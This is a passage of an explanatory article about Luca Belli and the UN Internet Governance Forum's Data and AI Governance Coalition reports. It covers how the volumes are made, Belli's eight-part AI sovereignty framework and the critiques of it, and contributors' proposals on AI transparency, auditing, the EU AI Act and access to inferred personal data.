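# Luca Belli and the reports of the UN Internet Governance Forum's Data and AI Governance Coalition

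## The coalition, its editors and how the reports are made

The Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance Coalition (DAIG) is a volunteer group of academics, lawyers, regulators and civil-society researchers who study how countries govern data and AI. It works within the Internet Governance Forum (IGF), a yearly United Nations meeting on internet policy. Luca Belli, a law professor in Rio de Janeiro, co-founded the coalition in 2023 and edits its reports with Walter B. Gaspar, a researcher at the same law school. The coalition has produced two volumes so far, *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2023) and *AI from the Global Majority* (2024). The academic publisher Springer issued both as commercial books in 2026.

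Belli uses "AI sovereignty" for a country's capacity to understand, develop and regulate AI systems while keeping control over them, and he links it to eight requirements, including data and electricity. "Global Majority" refers to the peoples of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Middle East, who make up most of humanity. The two editors think a handful of large companies and rich countries dominate the debate over AI rules, and they want the reports to include people from elsewhere. How well they succeed depends partly on who writes and checks the chapters.

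### The forum and its coalitions

The IGF came out of the World Summit on the Information Society, which the UN held in Geneva in 2003 and in Tunis in 2005. Governments in Tunis could not agree on who should oversee the internet's addressing system, so they asked the UN Secretary-General to convene a forum where they and other stakeholders could keep discussing such questions. The forum first met in Athens in 2006. Anyone can attend, including officials, company employees, engineers, academics and campaigners. It cannot make rules or settle disputes, so any influence it has comes from participants taking ideas back to bodies that can.

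The forum operated under temporary mandates for almost twenty years, two of five years and one of ten. In December 2025 the General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the summit (WSIS+20) and made the IGF a permanent UN forum, but did not give it power to bind governments or companies.

Between the yearly meetings, much of the forum's work happens in dynamic coalitions, which are self-organised groups that each focus on one issue. Before the forum's secretariat will recognise a coalition, its founders need an action plan, a mailing list and backers from several kinds of stakeholder. Membership is open. A coalition can publish whatever its members write, but its publications, like the forum's panel discussions, have no legal force.

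### From a course in Rio to the UN

The Data and AI Governance Coalition (DAIG) grew out of the Data Governance School LatAm, a course that the Center for Technology and Society at FGV Law School runs in Rio de Janeiro. FGV is the Getulio Vargas Foundation, a Brazilian university and think tank. The *Dynamic Coalition on Data and Artificial Intelligence Governance 2023 Yearly Report* (2023) describes the school as the coalition's inception meeting. People there agreed that no suitable venue existed for discussing data and AI governance with a focus on the Global South, and decided to create one. The *DAIG Activity Report 2024* (2024) gives April 2023 as the coalition's starting date.

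The coalition held its first IGF session in Kyoto in October 2023, on whether generative AI can be compatible with data protection law. The members' questions for 2024 were which privacy principles should apply to generative AI, and whether data protection statutes should extend to non-personal data, which makes up most training data. The coalition's name covers AI in general, but many of its members came to the subject through data protection, and the authorship of the first report reflects that.

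Belli links the course, the coalition and the books. The Kyoto edition lists him as co-founder and co-coordinator of DAIG. He directs the FGV center that ran the course and heads its CyberBRICS project on digital policy in the BRICS countries (a group named after Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa). The project helps explain why the first volume's opening part covers Brazil, South Africa and India. Belli later used the same framework for a wider study of AI sovereignty in the BRICS.

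Before moving to Rio, Belli worked on internet governance for the Council of Europe, the human rights organisation in Strasbourg, and was its expert on network neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Before DAIG, he had also helped set up IGF coalitions on network neutrality, platform responsibility and community networks. Those coalitions published edited volumes too, so Belli already knew how to produce them when DAIG started.

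Belli also directs the conference on Computers, Privacy and Data Protection in Latin America (CPDP LatAm), which meets in Rio every July. Belli and Gaspar (2025) write in *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, a pre-print of the first volume's Springer edition, that Latin American members of the coalition meet there regularly to debate what should go on the coalition's agenda. The 2024 panel included Jonathan Mendoza Iserte of Mexico's data protection authority and María Julia Giorgelli of the Buenos Aires ombudsman's office, who had both written for the first volume, as well as the UN's expert on privacy and a government minister.

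Gaspar earned a law degree at FGV in 2015 and then a master's in public health, with research on patents and access to medicines in Brazil. He coordinated the Brazilian branch of Universities Allied for Essential Medicines, a campaign group, for three years. When the first volume came out, he was a researcher on the CyberBRICS project and a doctoral student in public policy at the Federal University of Rio de Janeiro. By August 2026 he was a professor at FGV, according to the list of reviewers in Belli and Bhinder's *Cooperative Digital Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report for the intergovernmental Digital Cooperation Organization.

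### How a report comes together

A volume starts with a public call. For the second report, the IGF Data and AI Governance Coalition's *Call for Essays on: AI from the Global Majority* invited researchers and practitioners to send essays of 1,000 to 2,500 words, with up to three authors each, by 25 August 2024. The coalition accepted previously published work. Authors gave their names only in the covering email to the editors, Belli and Gaspar, so that reviewers would not know who had written each essay.

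The reviewers were the other authors. Everyone who submitted a paper had to review someone else's within ten days for novelty, theoretical soundness and quality of presentation. Authors could then improve their drafts. The coalition promised to publish the selected papers open access under Creative Commons licences, and it invited the authors to present them at the IGF in Riyadh that December, at their own expense.

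The whole process, from deadline to launch, took under four months. Papers get less scrutiny than they would at a journal, since each referee is another applicant with a week and a half to do the review. The 2,500-word limit leaves room for a position or a short case study but not much evidence, though most of the Kyoto chapters ran longer, at 14 to 22 pages. None of the coalition's yearly reports gives the number of papers it received or turned down, so it is hard to know how selective the editors are. The chapters are best read as informed essays, and those that report original data need to be checked individually.

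Two of the conditions fit poorly with the coalition's purpose. Someone in Nairobi or La Paz has to find the money to travel if they want to present a chapter in person. The 2024 call also required submissions in English, whereas the Kyoto volume had three chapters in Spanish, from authors in Mexico and Argentina. The editors had those chapters translated for the later edition.

A comment period follows the launch. The Kyoto volume was a preliminary version, and the coalition collected comments at the session and through an online form. Belli and Gaspar write in the pre-print that they incorporated all of them. Springer then publishes the revised book, and the CyberBRICS website offers a free pre-print of the non-final chapters. The free copy matters a good deal to readers outside rich universities, because the e-book of either volume costs about €231.

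### What "official outcome" means

Neither volume is a statement of United Nations positions, and no government negotiated the text, although both subtitles include the words "official outcome" and the letters "UN". In a disclaimer at the front of the first volume, the editors state that the authors' views "do not necessarily reflect those of the United Nations Secretariat". A second notice in the Kyoto edition applies the same disclaimer to FGV.

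"Official" here means that the coalition presents the book at the IGF as its product for the year. It does not imply that members agree, and the first volume includes a chapter by the lawyer Divij Joshi that questions the limits of Belli's framework. The preface may add to the confusion about the book's relation to the UN, because Ana Brian Nougrères, the UN Special Rapporteur on the right to privacy, refers in it to "the UN DAIG Coalition". Special rapporteurs are independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, and they do not speak for the UN.

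### Editions and dates

The coalition has launched two volumes, and each has an IGF version and a Springer version:

- October 2023, Kyoto: preliminary version of *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*, with 22 chapters. FGV's law school appears as publisher in a library record for Belli and Gaspar (2023).
- December 2024, Riyadh: *AI from the Global Majority*, which the coalition launched at a joint session with the IGF's Dynamic Coalition on Data and Trust.
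- January 2026: Springer edition of the first volume, 343 pages.
- April 2026: Springer edition of the second volume, with 25 chapters in the contents list that CyberBRICS (2026) posted.

Sources disagree about the third of these dates. The pre-print has "2025" in its page headers, and a notice from the Digital Constitutionalism Network, *DCN Member Nicola Palladino Publishes Chapter on AI Accountability*, gives the same year. But one bookseller dates the hardback, Belli and Gaspar's *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability* (2026), to 3 January 2026, and another dates the e-book to 20 January. Belli called the book "just published" in an email of 6 February 2026, which De Silva-Mitchell (2026) forwarded to another IGF coalition as *New Book*. January 2026 fits this evidence best, and the editors probably expected the book to appear in 2025 when they prepared the pre-print.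 For the second volume, *AI from the Global Majority* (2026), a bookseller dates the e-book to 5 April 2026, and Belli announced the book on 20 April in an email that De Silva-Mitchell (2026) forwarded as *New book*.

The editors describe the volumes as annual reports, but no new volume appeared in 2025. The coalition's *DAIG Activity Report 2025* (2025) lists the updated first volume, a one-day event in Rio and a call for papers on AI safety and security for 2026.

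The first volume changed between Kyoto and the pre-print, which has 24 chapters. The pre-print drops Giuseppe Cicu's chapter on building AI governance into company management, although Brian Nougrères's preface still describes it. The pre-print also adds three chapters. Yves Poullet, an emeritus law professor at Namur in Belgium, asks whether the European Union offers a "third way" on AI. Jake Okechukwu Effoduh, a human rights lawyer who teaches in Toronto, writes on regulation in Africa. The third is a concluding chapter on multistakeholder governance. Two older chapters, by Rolf Weber on regulatory models and by Wayne Wei Wang and Yue Zhu on China, have new titles.

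Effoduh's chapter fills a gap in the Kyoto volume, which had a part called "Asian and African Perspectives on AI Governance" with no chapter on an African country. That part had one chapter on China, two on India and one on technical standards for the "Majority World". The book's only African case study, on South Africa, was in an earlier part.

There is some doubt about Cicu, because the bookseller Schweitzer Online still includes his chapter among the 25 it lists for the Springer edition of *The Quest for AI Sovereignty, Transparency and Accountability*. That list also gives the China chapter under its old 2023 title, so it may reflect an earlier plan for the book. In his email, Belli mentions 23 essays, which would match the pre-print if he left either the introduction or the conclusion out of his count.

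### Who writes

The coalition credits the first volume to 34 authors, all of whom except Brian Nougrères wrote chapters. The Kyoto edition has biographies for 27 of these 33 chapter authors, and the pre-print adds one for Liisa Janssens, a Dutch researcher on military AI. A count by main affiliation therefore covers 28 of the 33.

Six of the 28 authors work in India, five in Brazil and three in Mexico. Argentina, China (with Hong Kong), Colombia, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom have two each, and Ireland, South Africa, Switzerland and the United States have one each. A few of these placements are judgement calls. Joshi, for example, divides his time between London and India. On this count, 21 of the 28 are in Global Majority countries. That is an achievement for a book on AI governance, but the geographic spread is uneven. Africa has a single resident author, the Middle East has none,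 and four of the six authors in India belong to one think tank, The Dialogue.

| Main affiliation | Authors |
|---|---|
| Universities, including doctoral and master's students | 11 |
| Think tanks and research institutes | 8 |
| Data protection authorities and an ombudsman's office | 5 |
| Lawyers, consultants, independent researchers and a retired executive | 4 |
| Technology companies | 0 |

DAIG calls itself multistakeholder, which in IGF usage means that governments, companies, academics and civil society all take part. Companies do attend the coalition's events, and people from Meta, the bank Nubank and the delivery firm iFood came to its one-day meeting in Rio in July 2025, but none wrote for the first volume. The contributor closest to industry is Rama Vedashree, who had retired as head of the Data Security Council of India and had earlier worked for Microsoft India. The volume's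 proposals for audits and disclosure therefore come mostly from people who would never have to carry them out. The government side is narrow too, because all five officials come from bodies that protect personal data or citizens' rights, and none from a ministry that buys AI or funds its development.

Six of the 28 biographies show a tie to FGV: those of the two editors; Ian Brown and Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze, both visiting professors there; Smriti Parsheera, a former CyberBRICS fellow; and Wang, a fellow in Rio. That share is not surprising, since the group began in an FGV classroom and editors everywhere recruit people they know. The ties matter more in the opening part, where Belli sets out his framework for AI sovereignty and two chapters respond to it. Snail ka Mtuze, who co-wrote the South African response, also sat on the advisory board of CyberBRICS, so Joshi's chapter on India is the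 only one of the four without a declared link to Belli's center.

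## AI sovereignty and the eight things it is said to require

Belli's chapter on Brazil sets out the main idea of the first volume. He argues that a country can pass good AI laws and still have little control over the AI its people use, because control also depends on things like chips, electricity, data and skills. He lists eight requirements for AI sovereignty, which he calls the Key AI Sovereignty Enablers (KASE). Together they form his "AI Sovereignty Stack".

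### Two wordings of the definition

The chapter's abstract in the Kyoto edition of Belli and Gaspar defines AI sovereignty as a country's capacity to "understand, muster and develop" AI systems while keeping control, agency and self-determination over them. The introduction uses "understand, develop and regulate" instead.

To muster means to gather, so the first wording is mostly about technical capability, while the second also includes law. A country that builds little AI but can make foreign suppliers follow its rules has some sovereignty under the second wording but little under the first. The second wording awkwardly makes the ability to regulate both part of sovereignty and one of the eight things sovereignty depends on.

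The later edition mostly uses the second wording, but its introduction still quotes the first. The two chapters that respond to Belli also start from different versions, with the one on South Africa quoting "muster" and the one on India quoting "regulate".

Belli takes "self-determination" from international law. The UN Charter and the main human rights covenants recognise peoples' right to pursue their own economic, social and cultural development, and he reads this as covering the choice of digital technologies. That right belongs to peoples, but his definition is about countries, which in practice usually means governments.

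Belli wants countries to have enough strategic autonomy to understand the systems they use, build some of their own and choose among several suppliers. He rejects AI "autarchy" (self-sufficiency) and accepts that digital trade brings large benefits. In the later edition of Belli and Gaspar, he also concedes that talk of digital sovereignty can verge on authoritarianism and protectionism.

Belli fears digital colonialism. He writes that a country using only foreign AI systems will probably become a "digital colony", exposed to its suppliers' technological choices, foreign sanctions and broken supply chains. Few countries are in quite that position, but Belli worries that others could drift towards it and then find the dependence very hard to reverse.

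### Why laws are not enough

The argument has four steps:

- AI will affect defence, health care, justice and infrastructure, so it matters who controls it.
- Regulation alone does not give a country that control.
- The other requirements depend on one another, so weakness in one spreads.
- A country that neglects one of them therefore risks becoming dependent on foreign suppliers.

Belli concludes that governments should manage all eight together. The authorities in charge of each would share information with one another and with the regulators of competition, consumer protection and finance.

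The second step has the best evidence. Brazil's modern data protection law, the LGPD, has been fully in force since 2021, yet two large US companies supplied online education platforms across the country without mentioning how they complied with it. In the later edition, Belli adds that in the law's first four years the regulator did not punish any organisation for breaking its "security by design" rule, while security incidents multiplied.

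The last step is weaker. Belli's argument gives governments good reason to look at all eight areas, but it doesn't show that failing in one makes a country a colony. The editors call the eight enablers "all equally important" in the later edition, but neither they nor Belli say why. Nearly every country has a gap somewhere, so if any gap meant dependence, almost no country would be sovereign. Belli comes close to accepting this when he says that most countries lack AI sovereignty and describes the full Stack as an ideal that may not be feasible for all of them.

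### The eight enablers in Brazil

Belli's findings for Brazil in the Kyoto edition of Belli and Gaspar were mixed:

- Data governance. Developers need large amounts of varied data, and a country needs a say in how companies collect it and send it abroad. Brazil had strong open data policies and the LGPD, but enforcement had barely begun, and a few foreign companies collected much of the personal data.
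- Algorithmic governance. This covers developing, using and regulating software. President Lula's first government made free and open-source software a national goal in 2003, but the Temer government reversed the policy in 2016 and public bodies turned to foreign providers. Belli also thinks Brazil did too little to create demand for local software, for example through public procurement, as China does.
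- Computational capacity. This means chips, servers and data centres. Lula's third government revived a support programme for semiconductors and suspended the sale of Ceitec, which Belli describes as Latin America's only semiconductor producer.
- Meaningful connectivity. People need internet access that is reliable, affordable and good enough to use fully. The number of Brazilians online had doubled in ten years, but many of them could use only a few apps freely.
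- Reliable electrical power. This was Brazil's strongest area. Belli writes that the country is independent in energy and gets 70% to 80% of what it needs from renewables, mainly hydropower. Poor planning and dry years can still push prices up.
- A digitally literate population. Brazil adopted a national policy for digital education in January 2023. Belli objects that it is aimed at the young, although AI is likely to change the jobs of adults who never had any such education.
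- Strong cybersecurity. Telecoms, banking and electricity each had their own rules, and Brazil had climbed an international ranking. It had no general cybersecurity law and no national agency.
- An appropriate regulatory framework. Congress was debating an AI bill, number 2338/2023. Belli welcomed its flexible terms but warned that they would mean little unless someone turned them into specific rules. The data protection regulator, he wrote, seemed "ineffective by design".

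He was harshest about the national AI strategy of 2021, which didn't say who would carry it out or how anyone would measure progress.

The introduction to the later edition renames several enablers. For example, "digitally literate population" becomes "capacity building", and "appropriate regulatory framework" becomes "AI-related risks". The second change is odd because risks are not enablers. It also fits poorly with Belli's complaint that legislators concentrate on risk and neglect the rest. His chapter on Brazil keeps the old heading.

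Brazil's science ministry announced a revision of the country's AI strategy in December 2023, and in 2024 the government proposed a Brazilian AI Plan, known as PBIA, for 2024 to 2028. In the later edition of Belli and Gaspar, Belli puts the plan's funding at about US$4 billion, mainly for computing, Brazilian models and education, which are three of his eight areas.

Belli doubts the Brazilian government's project to expand the Santos Dumont supercomputer. It is in Petrópolis, a small city in Rio de Janeiro state, far from both the power plants and the likely users. A country with plenty of clean electricity can still build its computers in the wrong place. The Senate passed the AI bill in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies.

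### How one gap leads to another

Belli's best example of interdependence is zero-rating. A mobile operator sells a cheap plan with a small monthly data allowance but doesn't count data used by a few apps, usually the dominant social media platforms. Customers on a tight budget stick to those apps because anything else uses up the allowance. According to Belli, more than 70% of connected Brazilians, and about 85% of poorer ones, have access mainly to these apps.

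The problem with mobile pricing then affects other parts of the Stack, first data and then software. The favoured platforms, mostly foreign, collect detailed data on most of the population. A Brazilian company can't build a comparable dataset to train its own models. In the later edition, Belli adds that such a company also struggles to find enough users to test and improve a product.

The data protection regulator can't solve this alone, because the cause lies in telecoms and competition policy. That is a good reason for the joint oversight Belli proposes.

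Belli takes the percentages from a 2021 study by the consumer group IDEC which, according to its title, covers only Brazil's middle and lower income classes (C, D and E), so the 70% figure may not hold for everyone online. He also does not measure how much the missing data holds Brazilian developers back. The missing data probably matters most for products that learn from users' behaviour, such as recommendation systems. Large language models rely heavily on text scraped from the web, which zero-rating does not keep from developers.

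Zero-rating can also serve the public interest. In South Africa, free access to government websites has helped make the internet more affordable.

### South Africa

Melody Musoni, a policy officer at a development policy think tank in the Netherlands, and the attorney Sizwe Snail ka Mtuze applied the eight enablers to South Africa. They conclude in the Kyoto edition of Belli and Gaspar that the framework "applies squarely" to the country.

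Electricity is South Africa's most obvious weakness. The state utility, Eskom, runs an ageing system, and daily power cuts limit how long people can use AI tools or work on new ones. At the start of 2023, 16.66 million of the country's 60.14 million people were not using the internet. The country also had no AI law or general cybersecurity law, but its data protection regulator had issued enforcement notices against the police and the justice department.

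The authors propose two additions. The first is interoperable digital public infrastructure, meaning shared public systems that can exchange data with one another. The second is a market for AI products, since a country has little reason to pay for research if nobody will buy the results. Belli makes a similar point when he says Brazil failed to stimulate demand for its software, but none of his eight headings covers demand.

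The finding that the framework "applies squarely" is weaker than it sounds, because any country has something to report under headings such as electricity or cybersecurity, which made the test very hard to fail.

A 2021 draft policy from the South African government proposed state ownership of data generated in the country, local storage, and replacing foreign companies with local ones. The Kyoto edition called its plan to give the state access to private companies' data "a glimmer of hope" for AI sovereignty. The government then dropped much of the draft, partly because it could not afford to own and run the data centres. In Belli and Gaspar's later edition, Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze call the 2024 policy "more progressive". They may well be right, but the eight enablers fit both policies equally well and do not help a government choose between them.

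### India and Joshi's objection

In his chapter for Belli and Gaspar, Divij Joshi calls the framework "pragmatic and useful" and accepts that a community needs the autonomy to set its own AI agenda, but he objects that autonomy is not sufficient. He argues that talk of sovereignty in India, Brazil and elsewhere is mainly about keeping out foreign interference, with little attention to who holds power inside the country.

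Indian telecoms are Belli's clearest case. Mobile coverage has improved greatly, and India adopted strong network neutrality rules in 2017. But in March 2023 five providers had 98.37% of all broadband subscribers, and the largest, Reliance Jio, had about 439 million. A country can do well on connectivity and still leave most of its population dependent on a few companies.

He has similar concerns about data and labour. Indian policy papers describe data as "oil", a raw material for industry, and the data protection act of 2023 exempts publicly available personal data. People therefore have little say when developers scrape what they have posted online. AI companies also depend on low-paid workers to label data and moderate content. If an Indian company replaced a foreign one, the eight enablers would not require it to treat these workers or the people whose data is scraped any better.

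Joshi suggests learning from the movement for indigenous data sovereignty, in which communities claim authority over data about themselves. He wants the interests of workers, users and affected communities to come first.

Belli could answer that self-determination is a right of peoples, so a government that ignores its own people does not deliver it. This reply would be fair, but it would concede most of Joshi's point, because none of the eight enablers covers democratic participation or working conditions.

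The editors respond directly in one sentence, which says that both chapters show a need for "further work" on market concentration, labour practices and community needs. The later edition repeats that sentence almost unchanged. It also makes two concessions, though its list still has eight items and does not include labour. Its introduction says that governments should regulate computing infrastructure to avoid concentration, and its conclusion warns that governments can use the language of sovereignty to justify trade restrictions or to build authoritarian features into AI.

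### When is a country sovereign?

The framework has no weights or thresholds, so it can't show whether a country has AI sovereignty or which of two countries is closer to it. Brazil has plentiful electricity and a timid data protection regulator, while South Africa has a more assertive regulator and regular power cuts. The two countries might score equally if all eight enablers are equally important, but nobody has said how to score them. Belli begins his chapter by asking whether Brazil is heading for sovereignty or dependency, and ends it with a list of strengths and gaps.

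This does little harm if governments use the framework as a checklist. The zero-rating example shows how it can reveal a problem that no single ministry would notice. It matters more when someone judges whether a particular country is sovereign, because that requires knowing who could cut off the country's access to each requirement and how long the country would take to replace it.

### Who coined the term, and who uses it now

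In the later edition, Belli and Gaspar write that Belli coined the concept of AI sovereignty in 2023. He presented it at a Carnegie Endowment conference that May and at the IGF in October. In his Kyoto chapter, he said only that the concept had no universal definition.

Evidence in the same book counts against the stronger claim. Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze write that a 2021 blueprint from Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, "highlights the importance of African AI sovereignty". They may be using a newer term for an older idea, but the idea would still have existed two years before Belli's chapter. It seems safer to credit him with the eight-part framework and his particular definition.

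The editors also complain that AI companies have "co-opted" the term. The chipmaker NVIDIA defined "sovereign AI" in a February 2024 blog post as a nation's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. The software company Oracle told customers they could achieve AI sovereignty with its cloud services, which offer more control over where they run AI and how they manage data. Belli and Gaspar think it naive to equate sovereignty with buying from a foreign vendor, particularly if the purchase creates a new dependence.

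The editors are right that a purchase alone doesn't give a government the skills or legal powers Belli has in mind. But NVIDIA's definition overlaps a good deal with his list, and he also accepts foreign trade. The disagreement is about how much a country can buy from one supplier before it becomes dependent, and a threshold would help settle that. The editors also give no evidence that the companies took the term from Belli. NVIDIA's post came after the Kyoto launch, but in it the company dates its work with governments on "sovereign AI capabilities" to 2019.

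Academic interest has grown too. According to CyberBRICS's *New AJIC Special Thematic Section*, the *African Journal of Information and Communication* has published two sets of articles on AI sovereignty in the BRICS countries. Aifang Ma wrote on Chinese regulation, Alexander Ignatov and Danil Kerimi on Russia's security-led approach, and Jai Vipra on "the good, the bad, and the ugly" of Indian policy. Another article, by Amrita Sengupta, Alexandre Costa Barbosa and Mila Samdub, examines how AI and digital public infrastructure affect each other in India and Brazil, a subject close to the first addition that Musoni and Snail ka Mtuze proposed.

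These articles are limited evidence of independent support for the framework. Belli wrote both introductions, and Gaspar co-wrote the article on whether the PBIA enables AI sovereignty. The other authors write on the same topic but do not necessarily accept the eight enablers.

Belli and Bhinder's August 2026 report for the Digital Cooperation Organization is also about AI sovereignty. The word "cooperative" in its title fits Belli's view that sovereignty does not require isolation.

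## Transparency and accountability: what the contributors ask for

Regulation is one of Belli's eight enablers, and much of the first volume is about what regulators should demand, which is usually transparency and accountability. The editors, Belli and Gaspar, complain that people of all kinds endorse these principles but often leave them "vaguely defined", and call this "unacceptable" from a regulatory point of view. They want transparency to be "meaningful", with specific criteria for what companies disclose and in what form.

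Transparency means giving people information they can use about how an AI system works and who makes decisions about it. Accountability is the duty to explain and justify decisions to others who can judge them against standards and impose sanctions. The editors see transparency as a means to accountability. If a bank customer learns why software rejected her loan application, she can dispute the decision, and a regulator can check whether the bank broke a rule. The information won't help her much if nobody can make the bank respond.

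The editors take the word "meaningful" from a model framework for digital platforms, which the IGF's coalition on platform responsibility presented in December 2022. Belli wrote it with six co-authors, including Rolf Weber and Ian Brown, who both have chapters in the first volume. Under the framework, a social media company would explain its moderation rules and publish data on which posts users reported, what it did about them and how appeals ended. Companies would agree on a common format, keep the data continuously available in machine-readable form and have third parties audit it.

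Weber thinks the same principles could apply to AI providers. They fit some AI services better than others. Removing a post is a separate decision that a platform can log and a user can appeal, but a chatbot's wrong answer isn't. The duties Weber lists also don't cover training data.

### Why disclosure often fails

Weber, a law professor in Zurich, divides transparency into three kinds in his chapter for Belli and Gaspar:

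- Procedural transparency: an organisation publishes clear rules about how it operates.
- Decision-making transparency: it gives reasons for its decisions, which the public can then examine.
- Substantive transparency: its rules set standards, such as rationality and fairness, that exclude arbitrary or discriminatory decisions.

People affected by an AI system need to know how it processes their data, who makes the decisions and what standards apply.

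Weber worries most that people don't understand what companies tell them. EU data protection law requires "clear and plain language", but he says AI companies often fall short. More detail can make readers lose track of what matters, and after enough similar warnings they stop taking any of them seriously. Weber cites the legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that compulsory disclosure can increase inequality and discourage lawmakers from finding better rules. He accepts that critics could contest parts of their argument.

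Even experts, such as regulators with access to the source code, can't easily work out why a machine-learning system reached a particular decision, because the system derived its decision model from data and uses a great many variables.

Weber divides accountability into timely information, standards for judging those in charge, and sanctions, so even perfect disclosure would provide only the first of the three.

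### Auditors and observers

Weber therefore wants to add auditability and observability. Auditability means arrangements that let an independent body verify what an AI provider says about its systems. He borrows a design that Ben Wagner and Lubos Kuklis proposed for large online platforms, which would work roughly like this:

1. A regulator asks a company for data about its service.
2. An auditing intermediary, separate from the regulator, gets access to the company's systems and checks that the data are accurate.
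3. The intermediary gives the regulator the verified information, while as few people as possible see the private data behind it.
4. The regulator decides whether to act.

A central intermediary would spare regulators from repeating one another's audits and help those that can't afford their own. The company would have fewer outside connections to protect from attackers. Keeping the audit separate would also make it harder for a regulator to exceed its powers.

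Weber leaves open whether the intermediary should be public or private and how much data it needs. He also warns that authoritarian governments could misuse it for strategic national interests. The risk comes partly from the design, since a government that controlled the intermediary could reach many companies' data through one body. The intermediary would need legal protection from both the state and the companies, but Weber doesn't say what that protection would look like.

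Observability means continuing access to data and interfaces so that researchers and the public can watch a system as it changes. Weber takes the idea from Bernhard Rieder and Jeanette Hofmann. An audit can go out of date quickly because providers keep altering their services. For example, if companies published their terms of service in machine-readable form, outsiders could track every change.

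These measures require people with the time and skill to examine AI systems. Melody Musoni, who co-wrote the chapter on South Africa, told the coalition's 2023 session in Kyoto that data regulators may lack the capacity and expertise to understand some AI tools, according to the IGF transcript. Without money for staff, they could make little use of an open interface.

To address information overload, Weber proposes giving different audiences different information. Individuals would learn how a provider uses their data and what decisions it may make about them. The public would get a general account of how the system works, and regulators would get evidence that the provider obeys the law.

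### Which company should answer

An AI product often passes through several companies. One trains a general model, another adapts it, and a third offers it to customers. Brown, a consultant on internet regulation, asks which of them should deal with a given risk. He would look at what information each company can pass on, which company has the best incentive to act, which can fix the problem most effectively, and how far contracts can assign responsibility.

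If a general model is biased against some group, every product built on it may have the same bias, so Brown thinks it is more efficient for the developer to fix the model once than for hundreds of customers to try. Small customers often can't change the model or see how the developer trained it, and they have little power to negotiate better contracts. But the developer can't foresee every use, so a clinic that uses the model, for example, would still need to test it in its own setting and have staff supervise it.

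Brown argues that developers should bear more responsibility the more tightly they control access to a model. He criticises OpenAI and Google for refusing to describe the architecture and training data of GPT-4 and Bard, and he wants governments to require standardised documentation by law. He is less sure about open-source models, which more outsiders can examine but whose developers have less power to prevent misuse. He doubts that restrictions on publishing them would work without an international agreement.

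Wayne Wei Wang and Yue Zhu describe a similar division of duties in China's Model AI Law, a proposal by scholars that has no legal force. A group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published it in August 2023, the month China's binding Interim Measures on generative AI took effect.

The first version distinguishes developers, providers and users. Providers offer AI commercially or to the public and have heavier duties than developers. A company that both develops and provides AI counts as a provider, so it can't avoid those duties by calling itself a developer. Developers and providers would have to keep technical records, since without them nobody can establish who caused a harm, and careless companies have less reason to take precautions. They would also have to disclose information and help one another comply. A developer would have to help a provider explain a system's purpose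 and basic workings to the public. This would partly solve the problem Brown raises about small customers, because they wouldn't need to bargain for that information.

The second version, from April 2024, is less strict in several ways. Companies would need a licence only for AI on a "negative list" and could register other systems instead. It reduces the liability of open-source contributors and offers a tax credit of at least 30% for investment in safety. It also removes a check on companies by dropping an article on mandatory safety evaluations, though other safety duties remain. Wang and Zhu present this as reducing the burden on companies.

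### Self-assessment in the EU's AI Act

In his chapter for Belli and Gaspar, Nicola Palladino, then a research fellow at Trinity College Dublin, doubts that the EU's AI Act of 2024 will hold companies to account, even though it is binding. He is concerned with external accountability, meaning a company's duty to justify itself to affected people, the public or an outside authority.

The Act's main duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, such as those that harm people's health, safety or rights if they go wrong. Providers must manage risks, keep records, allow for human oversight and show that a system complies before selling it. Palladino explains that a provider can certify itself if it follows official technical standards, while an outside "notified body" checks compliance if no standards exist. The final Act is looser, because Article 43 prescribes self-assessment for most uses on its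 high-risk list, including hiring and credit scoring, whether or not there are standards.

Palladino also worries that private organisations write the standards, because companies can have a lot of influence in them. The European Commission then has to judge the standards, but he thinks it lacks the expertise, and many of the experts it could ask have ties to industry. Once a product is on sale, national authorities can demand documents, impose penalties and order recalls, but they too may lack the staff. He would like large, specialised supervisors similar to data protection authorities. The European Parliament had proposed an independent AI Office, but the final Act put it inside the Commission.

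Critics quoted in the chapter also say the Act gives people too few ways to appeal. Articles 85 and 86 of the final text help a little by letting people complain to a national authority and, for some high-risk systems, ask for an explanation of a decision. Palladino hoped a separate law on AI liability would make compensation easier, but the Commission withdrew that proposal in 2025.

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amendment has also postponed the high-risk duties, to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. Until those dates, the Act doesn't require even the self-assessment that Palladino considers too weak.

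### What companies infer about people

In 2017 a French user of the dating app Tinder asked the company for her data. She received 800 pages, but Tinder refused to tell her what it had inferred about her from this data, saying its matchmaking tools were part of its intellectual property. Attamongkol Tantratian, a doctoral candidate in law at Indiana University, uses the case to show how trade secrets can prevent people from exercising their right to see their own data.

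European regulators confirmed in 2022 that inferences about a person count as personal data. The EU's data protection law gives people a right to access such data, but this right must not adversely affect the rights of others, including trade secrets. California's privacy law explicitly covers inferences, but the state's attorney general allows companies to withhold those that qualify as trade secrets. When a company withholds an inference, the person it describes can't correct it.

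Tantratian argues that many inferences don't qualify as trade secrets. A trade secret must be secret and valuable because it is secret, and its owner must take reasonable steps to keep it so. Someone's age range, guessed from a photo, is hardly secret. A company also doesn't need secrecy to profit from most inferences, since it can keep showing targeted advertisements even if a rival has reached the same conclusion about a customer.

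This second point doesn't always hold. A lender that predicts defaults better than its rivals would lose an advantage if they had its predictions. Tantratian makes a stronger argument from the history of American trade secrets law, which originally protected businesses against wrongs such as theft or breach of an agreement. A customer who asks what a company has predicted about her has committed no such wrong, and telling her differs from telling a competitor.

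Tantratian wants data protection authorities to issue guidance on these limits and make companies record in detail why they refuse a request. The proposal also fits Weber's concern about comprehensibility, because most people would understand a list of what Tinder's matching algorithm had inferred about them, even though few could make sense of the algorithm itself.

### Face recognition at Indian airports

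Digi Yatra uses facial recognition to let passengers in India enter airports and board flights. Smriti Parsheera, a doctoral researcher in Delhi, studied how open its operators were about it. She argues that debates about transparency focus too much on algorithms, and examines three layers of the project.

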